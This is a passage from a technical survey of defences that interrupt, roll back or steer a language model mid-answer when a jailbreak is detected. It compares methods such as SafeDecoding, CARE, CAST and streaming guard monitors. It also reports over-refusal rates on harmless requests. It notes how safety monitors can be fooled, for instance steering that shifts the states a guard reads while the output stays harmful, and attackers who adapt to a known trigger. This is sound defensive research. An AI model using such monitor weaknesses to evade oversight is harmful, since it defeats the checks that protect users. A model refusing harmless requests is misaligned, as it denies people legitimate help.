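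Training the expert to refuse partway through a harmful answer can help, but the results conflict. Fang and colleagues trained their expert on refusals that follow up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Reweighting only two tokens with this expert lowered the attack success rate (ASR) after 40 harmful tokens from 68.5% to 7.3%. Shen and colleagues used SafeDecoding with an expert trained on similar data, and the ASR after 40 harmful tokens fell only from 46.4% to 39.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies differed in expert training and decoding settings, and neither paper resolves the conflict.

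Shen and colleagues' gated method outperformed SafeDecoding on Vicuna even when both used the same small expert. After 10 harmful tokens, the ASR was 53.9% with SafeDecoding and 4.9% with the gated method. Unlike SafeDecoding, the gated method can reweight at any point in the answer and can pick tokens that only the expert ranks highly. Either difference could explain the gap.

None of these tests goes beyond 40 harmful tokens. By token 200, a harmful response would be much longer than the longest harmful openings in the expert's training data. The Gemma model that Zhang and colleagues trained with the same method often failed to refuse after 500 harmful tokens. An expert like that would probably often favor the harmful continuation, but nobody has tested reweighting with one at that depth.

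#### Reweighting at every step

In *Root Defence Strategies* (October 2024), Zeng, Shang and colleagues had already tried a version without an expert or a switch. At every token, their method takes the model's most probable candidates, predicts the hidden state each would lead to, and scores these states with a classifier trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. It then picks the candidate with the best score. Because the method runs throughout every answer, it can't fail to start when needed.

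Surprisingly, the classifier scored refusal tokens as more harmful than compliant ones after a harmful request, perhaps because the hidden state before a refusal more strongly indicates that the request was harmful. The published formula therefore picks the candidate with the highest harm score, even though the text describes picking the least harmful.

On Vicuna-7B, the share of harmful requests that got a compliant answer fell from 42.3% to 5.3%, compared with 7.0% for SafeDecoding. The model refused none of the harmless XSTest requests, while SafeDecoding made it refuse 64%. All the harmful requests were plain, so the results are weak evidence about jailbreaks. The method generated 73 tokens per second with a small add-on that predicts the hidden states and 21 without it, compared with 42 for the undefended model.

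Because the method can only reorder the model's own top candidates, it fails if none of them is safe. Reordering tokens in the middle of a sentence can also damage the text. None of these papers measures how coherent an answer is just after an intervention, but Zeng and colleagues print an example. The model's answer to a question about the best way to steal a car begins like an explanation, then switches to a warning that this "is not advisable". A few sentences later, it gives ways to "access a car without permission", such as renting one.

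## Acting after unsafe text has appeared: stopping, rolling back and steering

Detecting a jailbreak partway through an answer leaves fewer options than detecting it before the first token. An application can delete text it has already shown, but the user may have read or copied it. The text also influences what the model writes next. Models seldom refuse once they have begun a harmful answer, so a defence that leaves the text in the model's context has to work against the model's tendency to continue it.

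A hard stop avoids this problem by ending the answer. SafeProbing does this with a fixed refusal, which Zhao and colleagues say light post-processing could improve. A stop works at any point in the answer because it doesn't depend on what the model would have written next. But a false alarm cuts off a harmless answer.

A rollback deletes the latest text and lets the model try again. Steering keeps the text and changes the hidden states from which the model computes its next tokens. Either method can let the model finish a harmless answer after a false alarm, but may fail to make a harmful answer safe.

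### How far to go back

A rollback needs a trigger and a rule for how much to delete. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) separates these two decisions for models that write code. Tests after each statement check for errors. When they find one, the system first returns to the line with the error. If the model fails there twice in a row, the system uses the model's uncertainty to choose an earlier point. C-SafeGen, from Kang and colleagues, always goes back one claim.

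The choice matters because a safe prefix can still lead almost inevitably to unsafe text. For some safe prefixes in the *SingProbe Technical Report*, three to five of the eight sampled continuations turned unsafe, so a second attempt would have a fair chance of staying safe. Five independent attempts would all turn unsafe about 3% of the time if half of all continuations are unsafe, but 77% of the time if 95% are. In the latter case, it would be better to go back further or change how the model writes.

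### CARE: discard the buffer and try again

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a rollback with a buffer that hides the latest b tokens from the user. Each time the model writes a new token, the buffer releases its oldest one. Every b/2 tokens, a guard model reads the request and the whole answer so far, including the hidden part. If it classifies the text as unsafe, the program deletes all b hidden tokens, restores the model's stored calculations to the point before those tokens, and generates b new ones with an intervention applied. The program repeats this until the guard passes the text or it reaches N attempts.

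The main experiments used a 40-token buffer, so the guard ran every 20 tokens. In the cinema example, where the ending begins at token 61, the result depends on which check flags the text.

| Alarm at token | Tokens deleted | Part of the ending already released |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 41–80 | Nothing |
| 100 | 61–100 | Nothing |
| 120 | 81–120 | 20 tokens |

The buffer prevents exposure if the detection delay is shorter than b tokens. In the last row, the rollback can't remove the first 20 tokens of the ending. The guard also reads released text, so those tokens may keep triggering it whatever the model writes next.

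In Hu and colleagues' own intervention, introspection, the program shows the model the request and its partial answer and prompts it to write a brief self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The program puts this self-criticism at the start of the empty buffer, and the model continues from there. A self-criticism longer than the buffer gets cut off.

The process is described as invisible to the user, but the reflection becomes part of the answer, so the user reads an apology for text that the program has deleted. In one published example, the model apologises three times in a single answer.

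If all N attempts fail, the program keeps generating, so harmful text can still get through. Hu and colleagues suggest adding a hard refusal at that point as future work.

#### The same action, always and on demand

CARE allows an unusually direct test of what a trigger adds, because Hu and colleagues ran two existing interventions both on every token and only after an alarm. The first, contrastive decoding, subtracts the raw scores of an "amateur" model from those of the protected model:

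z = z_protected − α · z_amateur.

The amateur is an uncensored version of the same model, instructed to obey every request. This method steers generation away from the amateur, rather than towards a safe expert as SafeDecoding does. The second intervention, Args decoding, adds the guard's safety score to each of the ten most probable tokens.

The protected model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the questions came from BeaverTails, which contains sensitive questions rather than jailbreaks. Without a defence, 12.28% of answers were harmful. The quality score is how often GPT-4o preferred an answer to its own answer, with strong preferences counting three times. The table shows both interventions at full strength, with a 40-token buffer and up to five attempts for the versions that use rollback.

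| Version | Harmful answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, always on | 6.55% | 0.01 |
| Contrastive decoding after an alarm | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| Args decoding, always on | 11.59% | 53.12 |
| Args decoding after an alarm | 6.59% | 56.20 |
| Rollback and ordinary resampling | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| Rollback and introspection | 4.53% | 55.95 |

Contrastive decoding is useless when it runs constantly but works fairly well when a trigger turns it on only as needed. The formula is probably why constant use fails. At α = 1, the scores cancel out for a word that both models rate equally highly, so the word loses its advantage over nonsense. This does little damage in a few 40-token stretches but ruins a whole answer. The comparison shows that a trigger can make an action usable even if it is too destructive to run constantly. But no operator would run contrastive decoding constantly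 at that strength, so the gap for Args decoding, about three points of quality, is a better guide to how much a trigger adds to a well-tuned action.

The safety figures are harder to interpret because the versions with a trigger also delete text and try again. Rollback with ordinary resampling lowered the harmful share by 2.2 points, and adding contrastive decoding lowered it by another 5.5 points. Contrastive decoding without rollback lowered it by 5.7 points. On these numbers, contrastive decoding improved safety by about the same amount with or without rollback, and the trigger's main benefit was preserving quality.

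The guard that raised the alarms also judged the final answers. The harmful share under CARE therefore partly counts answers that its own guard still flagged after intervention, and it leaves out any harm the guard doesn't recognise. Among the always-on versions, only Args decoding had a similar advantage, because it used the guard's scores. The quality scores don't have this problem, since GPT-4o judged them. A cleaner test would use a separate judge and add a version that rolls back as often as CARE but at random points, to separate the benefit of good timing from the benefit of intervening less.

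#### Stronger interventions and fewer checks

With the trigger in place, stronger contrastive decoding improved safety but moderately reduced quality. As α rose from 0 to 0.5, the harmful share fell only from 10.06% to 9.17%, and quality hardly changed. From 0.5 to 1, the harmful share halved to 4.57% and quality fell by eight points.

Hu and colleagues also tried a version that rolls back once, keeps the intervention on for the rest of the answer, and stops checking. At full strength it was safer than the original, with 3.54% harmful answers, but quality fell to 45.41. At lower strengths it was slightly less safe. They report an average wait of about 39.9 tokens for this version, compared with 57.7 for the original. The 39.9-token figure is less than one full buffer, so it can't include the wait for replacement text, which their formula includes.

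Introspection matched the safety of full-strength contrastive decoding with better quality. Inserting the opening phrase "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized" alone lowered the harmful share from 10.06% to 6.09%. Asking for a reflection alone lowered it to 5.79%, and the complete method lowered it to 4.53%. Opening with "...wait" instead worked equally well. Like the header that Any-Depth Alignment inserts mid-answer, the phrase seems to give the model a new chance to refuse.

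#### A longer buffer or more attempts

An operator willing to make users wait longer can enlarge the buffer or allow more attempts. Hu and colleagues compared the two using introspection. They kept one attempt and increased the buffer from 20 to 60 tokens, then kept a 20-token buffer and increased the attempts from 1 to 28. They measured waiting time as

average wait = b · (1 + average number of attempts per answer).

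Allowing more attempts reduced the share of harmful outputs to about 4.5%, after which further attempts didn't help. A longer buffer reduced the share to about 1%, with an average wait of 120 tokens. Both approaches gradually lowered quality.

A longer buffer lets the program delete more of the text that leads up to the harm, which may explain why it worked better. But the comparison puts repeated attempts at a disadvantage. A 20-token buffer fits only the opening phrase and a few more words, so the program must have cut many reflections short. Extra attempts might still help with a 40- or 60-token buffer.

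The longest buffer may also have caused many false alarms. The formula gives an average wait of 120 tokens for a 60-token buffer only if the program makes an average of one extra attempt per answer. With the 40-token buffer in the main tests, it averaged about 0.43 extra attempts. Only 12% of the undefended answers were harmful, so an average of one extra attempt would mean that either the guard interrupted many harmless answers or a few answers needed many attempts. Hu and colleagues don't report which of these happened.

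### Steering only when a condition holds

Steering adds a direction v to the hidden state at one or more layers:

h′ = h + αv.

Researchers usually find the steering vector v by comparing hidden states from examples of two behaviours, such as refusing and complying. Adding a refusal vector at every token makes a model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, so later methods add a gate that controls when to steer.

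*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CAST, which uses a refusal direction and a second direction, c, that represents a type of request. While the model processes the prompt, CAST projects the hidden state onto c and measures the similarity between the state and its projection. If the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold, CAST adds the refusal direction at every token of the answer. It checks this condition only once, so it decides whether to steer before the model generates the first token.

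SafeSwitch, from Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, waits slightly longer. It multiplies two probabilities:

p_unsafe = p(the request is harmful) × p(the model will comply).

In the main tests, SafeSwitch made its prediction after three answer tokens. Reading those tokens made the second estimate more accurate but the first less accurate, because the answer adds noise to a judgement about the request. If p_unsafe is above 0.5, SafeSwitch favours refusals by changing the last step, where the model turns its hidden state into scores for each word. The hidden state itself is not changed.

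The CAST and SafeSwitch teams each compared their gated method with the same intervention applied all the time. The table shows averages over seven models for CAST and four for SafeSwitch.

| Requests refused | No intervention | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, harmful | 43.8% | 93.0% | 84.0% |
| CAST, harmless | 1.8% | 85.4% | 3.6% |
| SafeSwitch, harmful | 29.2% | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| SafeSwitch, harmless but sensitive | 25.8% | 72.8% | 41.6% |

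In both cases, the gate reduces protection by seven to nine points and avoids most unnecessary refusals. SafeSwitch's harmless requests were chosen to provoke refusals, while CAST's were everyday instructions, so the last row is the harder test. SafeSwitch's protection may also be weaker on new kinds of request. Han and colleagues trained the refusal component on requests from the same two benchmarks they used for testing. When it was trained on requests from only one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 29.6% of harmful requests from the other, up from 6.6%.

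#### When the gate opens for the wrong requests

A gate that works on one kind of harmless request can fail badly on another. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) set CAST's threshold with the original search procedure and then gave the model school maths problems. The gate opened for many of them, and accuracy fell from 74.6% to 0.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.9% to 1.1% on Qwen2.5-7B. CAST competes with their own method, but retuning it would have to recover more than 70 percentage points on each model to restore the original accuracy. SafeSwitch barely affected the maths scores, but it reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama answered from 93.6% to 78.8%.

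Good maths or knowledge scores don't guarantee that a gate leaves harmless requests alone. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) took jailbreak prompts that had worked on particular models and added 29 similar prompts for each. Nineteen kept the harmful purpose, five kept the structure but asked for something harmless, and five used the same alarming words in a harmless context. In tests of constant steering, CAST and two adaptive methods, a model could refuse many of the harmless prompts while its score on the knowledge test MMLU stayed almost the same.

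#### Gating each step and each dimension

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) point out in *GAPS* that even a well-timed gate usually changes every number, or dimension, in the hidden state. Their method steers only some dimensions, chosen in two stages. Before deployment, it discards dimensions whose values don't reliably distinguish wanted from unwanted text. Then, at each token, it steers a remaining dimension only if its current value is more typical of unwanted text. For example, if a dimension averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with equal spread, GAPS would steer it at 1.4 but not at 0.6.

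GAPS works on top of another gate that decides whether to steer. The team tested it with DSAS, which varies the steering strength with a probe's score, and with a version of CAST that checks every token. For each version, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while keeping the loss of general ability within a fixed limit.

| Toxic continuations | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
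| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST + GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS + GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

Both token-level gates also produced more fluent text than constant steering at the same level of toxicity. Most of GAPS's improvement came from the check at each token. On Gemma with DSAS, that check alone lowered toxicity to 1.26%, compared with 2.06% for the fixed selection of dimensions alone. Changing less of the hidden state seems to allow stronger steering within the same limit. Fereidouni and colleagues tested toxic language and the removal of topics such as "baby" and "football", so nobody has shown that the method stops jailbreaks.

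#### Refusal first, then an alternative

ALTSTEER, from August 2026, changes the direction of steering during the answer. Kwon and colleagues wanted the model to refuse and then offer something useful instead of stopping at "I can't help with that". They used one direction for refusal and another for explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. At token i, their strengths are

λ_ref(i) = λ_ref(0) · (1 − √(i/T)) and λ_alt(i) = λ_alt(0) · (1 + √(i/T)),

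where T is the maximum length, 512 tokens. With the settings for Llama-3.1, the refusal strength starts at 1.5 and the alternative at 1.0. By token 128 they are 0.75 and 1.5, and at the end they reach 0 and 2.0.

To isolate the effect of this timing, Kwon and colleagues turned the gate off and compared five schedules on two sets of 100 harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers that both refused and offered an alternative or explanation.

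| Schedule | MaliciousInstruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 83% | 53% |
| Alternative first, then refusal | 79% | 72% |
| Refusal only, switching after the first sentence | 11% | 12% |
| Gradual change by position | 96% | 80% |
| Change guided by the hidden state | 97% | 83% |

The abrupt switch probably fails because a model steered only towards refusal often ends its answer after one sentence, before the second direction can take effect. The last schedule, which shifts towards the alternative when the hidden state becomes aligned with refusal, beat the fixed schedule by only one to three answers per hundred. The order of the two directions mattered less than one might expect, since the reversed schedule refused every request and beat constant steering on JailbreakBench.

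ALTSTEER improves the wording of refusals much more than it increases their number. Its gate opens if the hidden state at the end of the prompt points towards refusal on average across all layers, so it opens for requests the model is already inclined to refuse. With the gate on, Llama's refusal rate hardly changed on four sets of mostly plain harmful requests. A jailbreak that suppresses the model's tendency to refuse could also keep the gate closed.

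Encouraging the model to continue after a refusal also gives it more opportunities to reveal harmful details. ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama's answers that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%, but the share of those alternatives containing unsafe details also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. As a result, about 13% of all answers offered an alternative with unsafe details, up from 2%. A monitor should keep checking after the refusal, especially as the refusal steering fades.

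#### Checking whether the steering worked

If a monitor reads the same hidden states that steering changes, it may stop raising alarms while the output stays harmful. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) reports this failure in a video model. The developers took the steering direction from the states that their guard read. Steering pushed those states across the guard's boundary between harmful and harmless, but the harmful content remained in the video. When they instead checked the pixels of each regenerated piece of video before releasing it, they didn't interrupt any harmless streams. The equivalent for text is a guard that reads the regenerated text, as in CARE.

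### Matching the trigger to the cost of a false alarm

A trigger should be more sensitive when a false alarm does less harm. A mistaken hard stop deprives the user of a harmless answer, while a mistaken rollback inside a hidden buffer may only delay the answer briefly. The operator can therefore roll back on much weaker evidence than a hard stop requires.

The following example is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. The cinema chatbot's operator assigns a cost of 100 to a leaked ending, 20 to a hard stop on a harmless answer, and 1 to a rollback on a harmless answer. A hard stop always prevents the leak, but one rollback in ten fails to. If p is the probability that an answer will leak the ending, a hard stop is worthwhile when

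20(1 − p) < 100p, or p > 16.7%.

For a rollback, the condition is

1(1 − p) + 10p < 100p, or p > 1.1%.

The 10p is the expected cost of failed rollbacks. Suppose the operator handles 10,000 answers, 100 of which would leak the ending, and can choose between two triggers. The strict one catches 70% of leaks and fires on 0.5% of harmless answers, while the sensitive one catches 95% of leaks and fires on 10% of harmless answers.

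| Trigger and action | Leaks missed | Failed rollbacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, hard stop | 3,000 | 0 | 990 | 3,990 |
| Sensitive, hard stop | 500 | 0 | 19,800 | 20,300 |
| Strict, rollback | 3,000 | 700 | 50 | 3,750 |
| Sensitive, rollback | 500 | 950 | 990 | 2,440 |

The strict trigger is better for hard stops and the sensitive one for rollbacks. The operator could also roll back at the first alarm and stop only if the guard flags the new text too. This would catch some of the failed rollbacks, but it would also stop harmless answers that the guard wrongly flags twice.

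A false alarm in gated steering can do harm closer to that of a hard stop. CAST decides once whether to steer the whole answer, so a false alarm can make the model refuse a harmless request. A gate that checks every token can switch steering off again, but the words already changed remain in the answer.

Whether a rollback does little harm depends on the buffer and on what replaces the deleted text. Without a buffer, the user sees text disappear, and CARE's introspection may add a puzzling apology to a harmless answer. In this example, the sensitive trigger is the better choice for rollbacks only while the penalty for each false alarm is below about 2.4.

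## What published results show about timing

Choosing when to intervene by weighing leaks against false alarms requires knowing how many of each occur at each trigger time with the same detector and action. Hardly any published study measures this. Most compare complete defences that differ in detector, action, threshold and timing, and definitions of a successful attack vary between studies.

### Ten tokens into the answer

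Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with other defences when each had to decide after ten tokens whether to stop the answer. They attacked Qwen3-8B with six kinds of jailbreak, using 100 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and GPT-5 judged the answers. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over the six attacks.

| Defence | AdvBench | HarmBench |
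|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 16.7% | 2.2% |
| Streaming Content Monitor | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| ProbGuard-0.6B | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| ProbGuard-8B | 0.8% | 0.7% |

Each average covers 600 attempts. On AdvBench, 5 attempts succeeded against ProbGuard-8B and 22 against Llama Guard 3, a clear difference. On HarmBench the counts were 4 and 7, too close to rank the two, and the guard model XGuard also had 4. Qwen3Guard-Stream had the highest ASR of any defence on AdvBench, where two of the six attack methods accounted for 70 of its 100 failures. On HarmBench, it had a lower ASR than the Streaming Content Monitor.

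This test compares detectors only at token 10, so operators can't use it to judge whether that is a good point to check. It also puts recognition guards at a disadvantage. In normal use, Qwen3Guard-Stream would keep checking after token 10 and catch some of the answers it had missed, so 16.7% is its miss rate at one early checkpoint, not its overall ASR.

More seriously, the main results don't include a false alarm rate on harmless prompts at the thresholds used, so a defence that stopped every answer would score a perfect 0%. Huang and colleagues set each threshold to maximise F1 on held-out data from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. F1 penalises false alarms, but the penalty depends on how common unsafe answers are in that data. If half the answers are unsafe, a defence that flags everything still gets an F1 of 67. Unsafe answers are much rarer in ordinary traffic, where the same threshold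 could interrupt many harmless answers for each attack it stops.

The judge, GPT-5, adds further uncertainty because it flagged 41.4% of the answers labelled safe in PKU-SafeRLHF. That error rate can't apply unchanged to the jailbreak test, because even entirely safe answers would then have an expected ASR of about 41%, and the undefended ASR on HarmBench was only 37.8%. The dataset's labels may also be lenient, since DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro flagged 49.0% and 39.2% of the same "safe" answers. Whatever the true error rate, such mistakes favour defences that fire often, because a defence is marked as failing if it lets through a safe answer that GPT-5 wrongly flags, but as succeeding if it needlessly blocks that answer.

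### What counts as a successful attack

Suppose the cinema chatbot begins "I'm sorry, I can't reveal the ending", but then starts revealing it at token 61. A guard stops the answer at token 110, after the user has read 50 of the ending's 60 tokens.

| An attack succeeds if | Used to test | Result for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contains no refusal phrase | SafeDecoding, D-STT | Blocked |
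| A judge gives the answer its top harm rating | TrajGuard | Depends on how much the last ten tokens matter |
| No check raises an alarm | Any-Depth Alignment | Blocked |
| A judge finds the final output unsafe | SafeProbing | Blocked, because a refusal replaces the answer |

None of the four rules measures what the user has already read. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a few harmful tokens may appear before the cutoff, but their attack success rate doesn't count them. They also use two rules in their experiment with prefilled harmful text. If a model had no external guard, they searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, and if it had one, they accepted the guard's verdict.

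Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured how far such rules depart from human judgement. Five people rated 1,361 answers to harmful requests, covering 17 jailbreak methods and four models, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases overestimated the success of the attacks by an average of 0.48. It also tended to rank the 17 methods in the wrong order, with a rank correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. A GPT-4 judge, whose scoring method the SafeDecoding and TrajGuard tests also used, overestimated by 0.21. (TrajGuard counts only the top rating, which probably removes some of this bias.)

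Much of the overestimate comes from answers that don't refuse but contain nothing useful. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable. Their own measure takes this into account:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its average error in either direction was 0.08, compared with 0.58 for refusal phrases.

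These errors concern undefended models. With a defence that promotes apologies, such as SafeDecoding, searching for refusal phrases can produce errors in the opposite direction. Subtracting a constant therefore can't correct an ASR based on refusal phrases.

The requests also vary in quality. Souly and colleagues point out that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so a detector that is good at catching that one topic gets credit for it repeatedly.

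### The same guard, both early and late

TrajGuard's lead over guards that read only the prompt reflects both a different detector and different timing, and the effect of timing can be large. Liu and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of guardrails by Xunguang Wang, Zhenlan Ji and colleagues (2025), in which prompt filtering alone missed a large share of disguised jailbreaks. Detection improved substantially when the same guard also read the finished answer, but the user had to wait for the whole answer.

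Published results on Qwen3Guard-Stream's timing depend heavily on the test. In the Qwen team's own evaluation, the first flagged token usually fell inside the sentence that annotators had marked. *NExT-Guard* reports that both Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to fire too early, before the first explicitly risky token that human annotators had marked in each of 300 answers. In the ProbGuard comparison, many attacks got past Qwen3Guard-Stream at token 10, which makes it look slow.

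These results can all be correct, because the tests place the start of harm at different points. Kavumba and colleagues count any alarm up to the end of the marked sentence as on time because, they note, these sentences typically begin with neutral words.

*NExT-Guard* plots where alarms occur and where unsafe passages begin, as a share of each answer's length. The two distributions nearly match, but this doesn't show that the alarms are well timed on individual answers. The distributions can match even if the guard fires too early on half the answers and too late on the other half. The researchers also chose answers in which the unsafe passage was easy to locate.

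Many test sets contain few answers that can show whether an intervention is well timed, because the harm starts so early. The *SingProbe Technical Report* introduces a benchmark meant to correct this. Some of its answers open with background or a disclaimer, and others deal with several harmless questions first. Reviewers checked by hand where the harm starts, using prefixes that grow one sentence at a time. The version that other researchers have used has only 210 answers.

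### Studies that come close to isolating timing

*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) compared three streaming monitors under the same limit on false alarms: the paper's own monitor, ToRA; the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream; and SingProbe, a probe on hidden states. ToRA adds small trainable weights to the upper half of the protected model's layers and runs this modified copy alongside normal generation. The copy reuses the model's weights and stored calculations, so on a model with 0.6 billion parameters it made each token 3.5% slower, compared with 86% for a separate guard of the same size.

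They set each threshold to flag at most 5% or 1% of 1,703 harmless answers. They then replayed the 813 unsafe answers from the Qwen team's test and checked again for false alarms on harmless answers from BeaverTails.

| Monitor and limit | Unsafe answers detected | First alarm in the unsafe sentence | Median delay | False alarms on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 5% | 84.7% | 77.1% | 7 tokens | 8.6% |
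| SingProbe, 5% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 7 tokens | 4.8% |
| ToRA, 5% | 83.6% | 75.6% | 5 tokens | 8.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 1% | 61.0% | 43.3% | 17 tokens | 1.9% |
| SingProbe, 1% | 48.5% | 37.0% | 12 tokens | 1.3% |
| ToRA, 1% | 59.5% | 50.2% | 8.3 tokens | 1.8% |

Lowering the false alarm limit from 5% to 1% reduced Qwen3Guard-Stream's detection rate by 24 points and more than doubled its delay. A detection rate or delay is therefore nearly meaningless without a false alarm rate, which is the problem with the ProbGuard comparison. Detectors set to the same limit still had different false alarm rates on new data. SingProbe raised about half as many false alarms on BeaverTails as the other two, so a stricter threshold in practice may explain part of its lower detection rate.

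Factors other than a better detector may contribute to ToRA's shorter delay. Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two flagged tokens in a row, while ToRA needs one. ToRA also learned where harm begins from labels made by Qwen3Guard-Stream, and the main test comes from the Qwen3Guard-Stream team. On the SingProbe benchmark, SingProbe had the highest AUC, at 98.6, compared with 94.5 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 92.8 for ToRA. The language model that labeled where harm begins in that benchmark had also labeled SingProbe's training data. Scores on each benchmark may therefore partly reflect agreement with its makers' idea of where harm begins.

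The most informative results come from experiments that changed only ToRA's training. With labels only at the end of each training answer, ToRA detected 19.9% of unsafe answers at the 5% limit. Adding labels at 128 more positions raised this to 83.5%, while F1 on finished answers stayed near 81.5. In a single pilot run without marked onsets, ToRA detected 85.0%, slightly more than the final version, but with a median delay of 25 tokens instead of 5. An operator therefore can't infer when a monitor will raise the alarm from its accuracy on finished answers or the share of unsafe answers it detects.

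In SafeProbing, Zhao and colleagues tested timing more directly by varying only the check schedule and keeping the detector, its threshold and the refusal fixed. Most of the benefit came from replacing one check at the end with checks at 5% of the steps. For ReNeLLM attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, going from 5% to 10% raised the share of safe responses by only 3.7 points, to 85.2%, and increased the slowdown from 12% to 24%.

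SafeProbing's end check may have failed more because of its detector than its timing, since a reassuring last sentence can hide the harm from it. SelfEval, which asks a model whether its own finished answer is harmful, also runs only at the end. On the same model, it got 87.7% safe responses against AutoDAN-Turbo, compared with 28.8% for SafeProbing's end check. Against ReNeLLM the figures were 70.4% and 33.1%, but against DRA SelfEval did worse, with 41.3% compared with 61.5%. A late check can therefore work well if the detector is suited to finished text and the application hasn't already streamed the answer.

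The fixed threshold also favours schedules with more checks, because a single check at the end might have allowed a higher threshold for the same number of wrong refusals. In a version without extra training, Zhao and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.5 increased the average share of safe responses from 75.1% to 93.1%, but also increased wrong refusals on XSTest from 10 to 38 of 250 requests.

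Liu and colleagues varied TrajGuard's alarm threshold and plotted GCG's attack success rate against the number of calls to the judge. A few more calls brought the success rate close to zero, but the plot doesn't show false alarms.

The choice of layer has had a better-designed test. *TERM* (2026), a defence that changes hidden states when it detects a jailbreak, varied the detection and intervention layers separately on Llama-3.1-8B, with the intervention always at the detection layer or later. Across interventions at layers 12, 16 and 24, the average share of attacks stopped ranged only from 94.0% to 99.0%, but over-refusal on XSTest ranged from 1.2% to 11.2%. Comparing attack success rates alone would therefore have shown little difference between the layers. Detecting and intervening at layer 12 gave the lowest over-refusal and still stopped 99.0% of attacks. However, *TERM* did not vary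 how far into the answer the intervention happened.

### Retesting SafeDecoding

Retests should show whether a result depends on its original setting, though most come from teams with a competing method and so aren't fully independent. Even so, the results for SafeDecoding differ too much to ignore. The original tests on Vicuna found attack success rates of 0% to 4% for four well-known attacks. Zhao and colleagues trained new experts with the official code, kept the default settings, and found almost no benefit on Qwen2.5-7B.

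The average there combines improvements and declines. SafeDecoding raised the share of safe responses to PAIR prompts from 49.0% to 59.8%, but lowered it from 93.8% to 67.5% against an attack that fills the prompt with examples. GPT-4.1's average harm rating for ReNeLLM barely changed, from 4.74 to 4.72 out of 5. The models, the attacks and the judge all differed from those in the original tests, so the retest can't show which change caused the difference in results. It does show that the Vicuna results aren't a general estimate of what a two-token window achieves.

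Scores on finished answers are much easier to reproduce than delays. Zibakhsh and colleagues came within 0.6 points of the published F1 for Qwen3Guard-Stream on 12 of 14 benchmarks. No comparable check exists for most published delays.

### A test that varies only the timing

A fair test would use one detector and one action, and vary only the schedule. The simplest action to study is a hard stop, because it doesn't alter the text before it. Researchers could record complete answers from an undefended model, score every prefix once with the detector, and calculate what any schedule would have done. Replaying answers, as Zibakhsh and colleagues did, is enough to test a hard stop. Rollback, steering and reweighting need live runs, because the first intervention changes all the text that follows.

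The answers should come in matched pairs, like those Lenin and colleagues built, so that a detector can't score well by judging only the prompt. Lenin and colleagues caution that their pairs favour guards trained on data from the same process, so new pairs should come from a source that none of the detectors was trained on. The harm should begin at once in some answers, after a few dozen tokens in others, and after several hundred in the rest. Annotators should record the earliest and latest points where the harm could defensibly be said to begin.

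Each schedule needs its own threshold, set so that all of them stop the same share of harmless answers. At least one comparison should also give every schedule the same number of checks, because otherwise readers can't tell whether a schedule did better because of when it checked or how often. For example, one schedule could run five checks within the first 25 tokens, another could spread five evenly over the answer, and a third could run five near the end.

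The results should give ASR, exposure and over-refusal together. Suppose two schedules stop the same share of harmless answers, and each faces 100 attacks that would reveal a 60-token ending. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Early checks | Late checks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped | 80 | 90 |
| Tokens of the ending shown before a stop | 5 | 40 |
| ASR, counting any alarm as a block | 20% | 10% |
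| Average tokens of the ending shown per attack | 16 | 42 |

The late schedule has half the attack success rate but reveals more than twice as much of the ending. The better schedule depends on whether a few words can do damage or only a complete answer can. A judge like the one Souly and colleagues built could help by rating the text the user saw, rather than the full answer or the refusal that replaced it.

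### Attackers who know the trigger

An attacker who knows when a defence acts, and on what evidence, may adapt to it. Most of the tests above don't measure this because the researchers prepared the attacks without the defence in place. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, developed their PAIR prompts against Vicuna and then used them on other models protected by SafeProbing. These results therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the defence or don't adapt to it.

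Liu and colleagues leave the question open for TrajGuard. Xu and colleagues proposed choosing SafeDecoding's window length m at random but didn't measure how much this would help. A test of a random window would have to count repeated attempts, since each attempt uses only one value of m.

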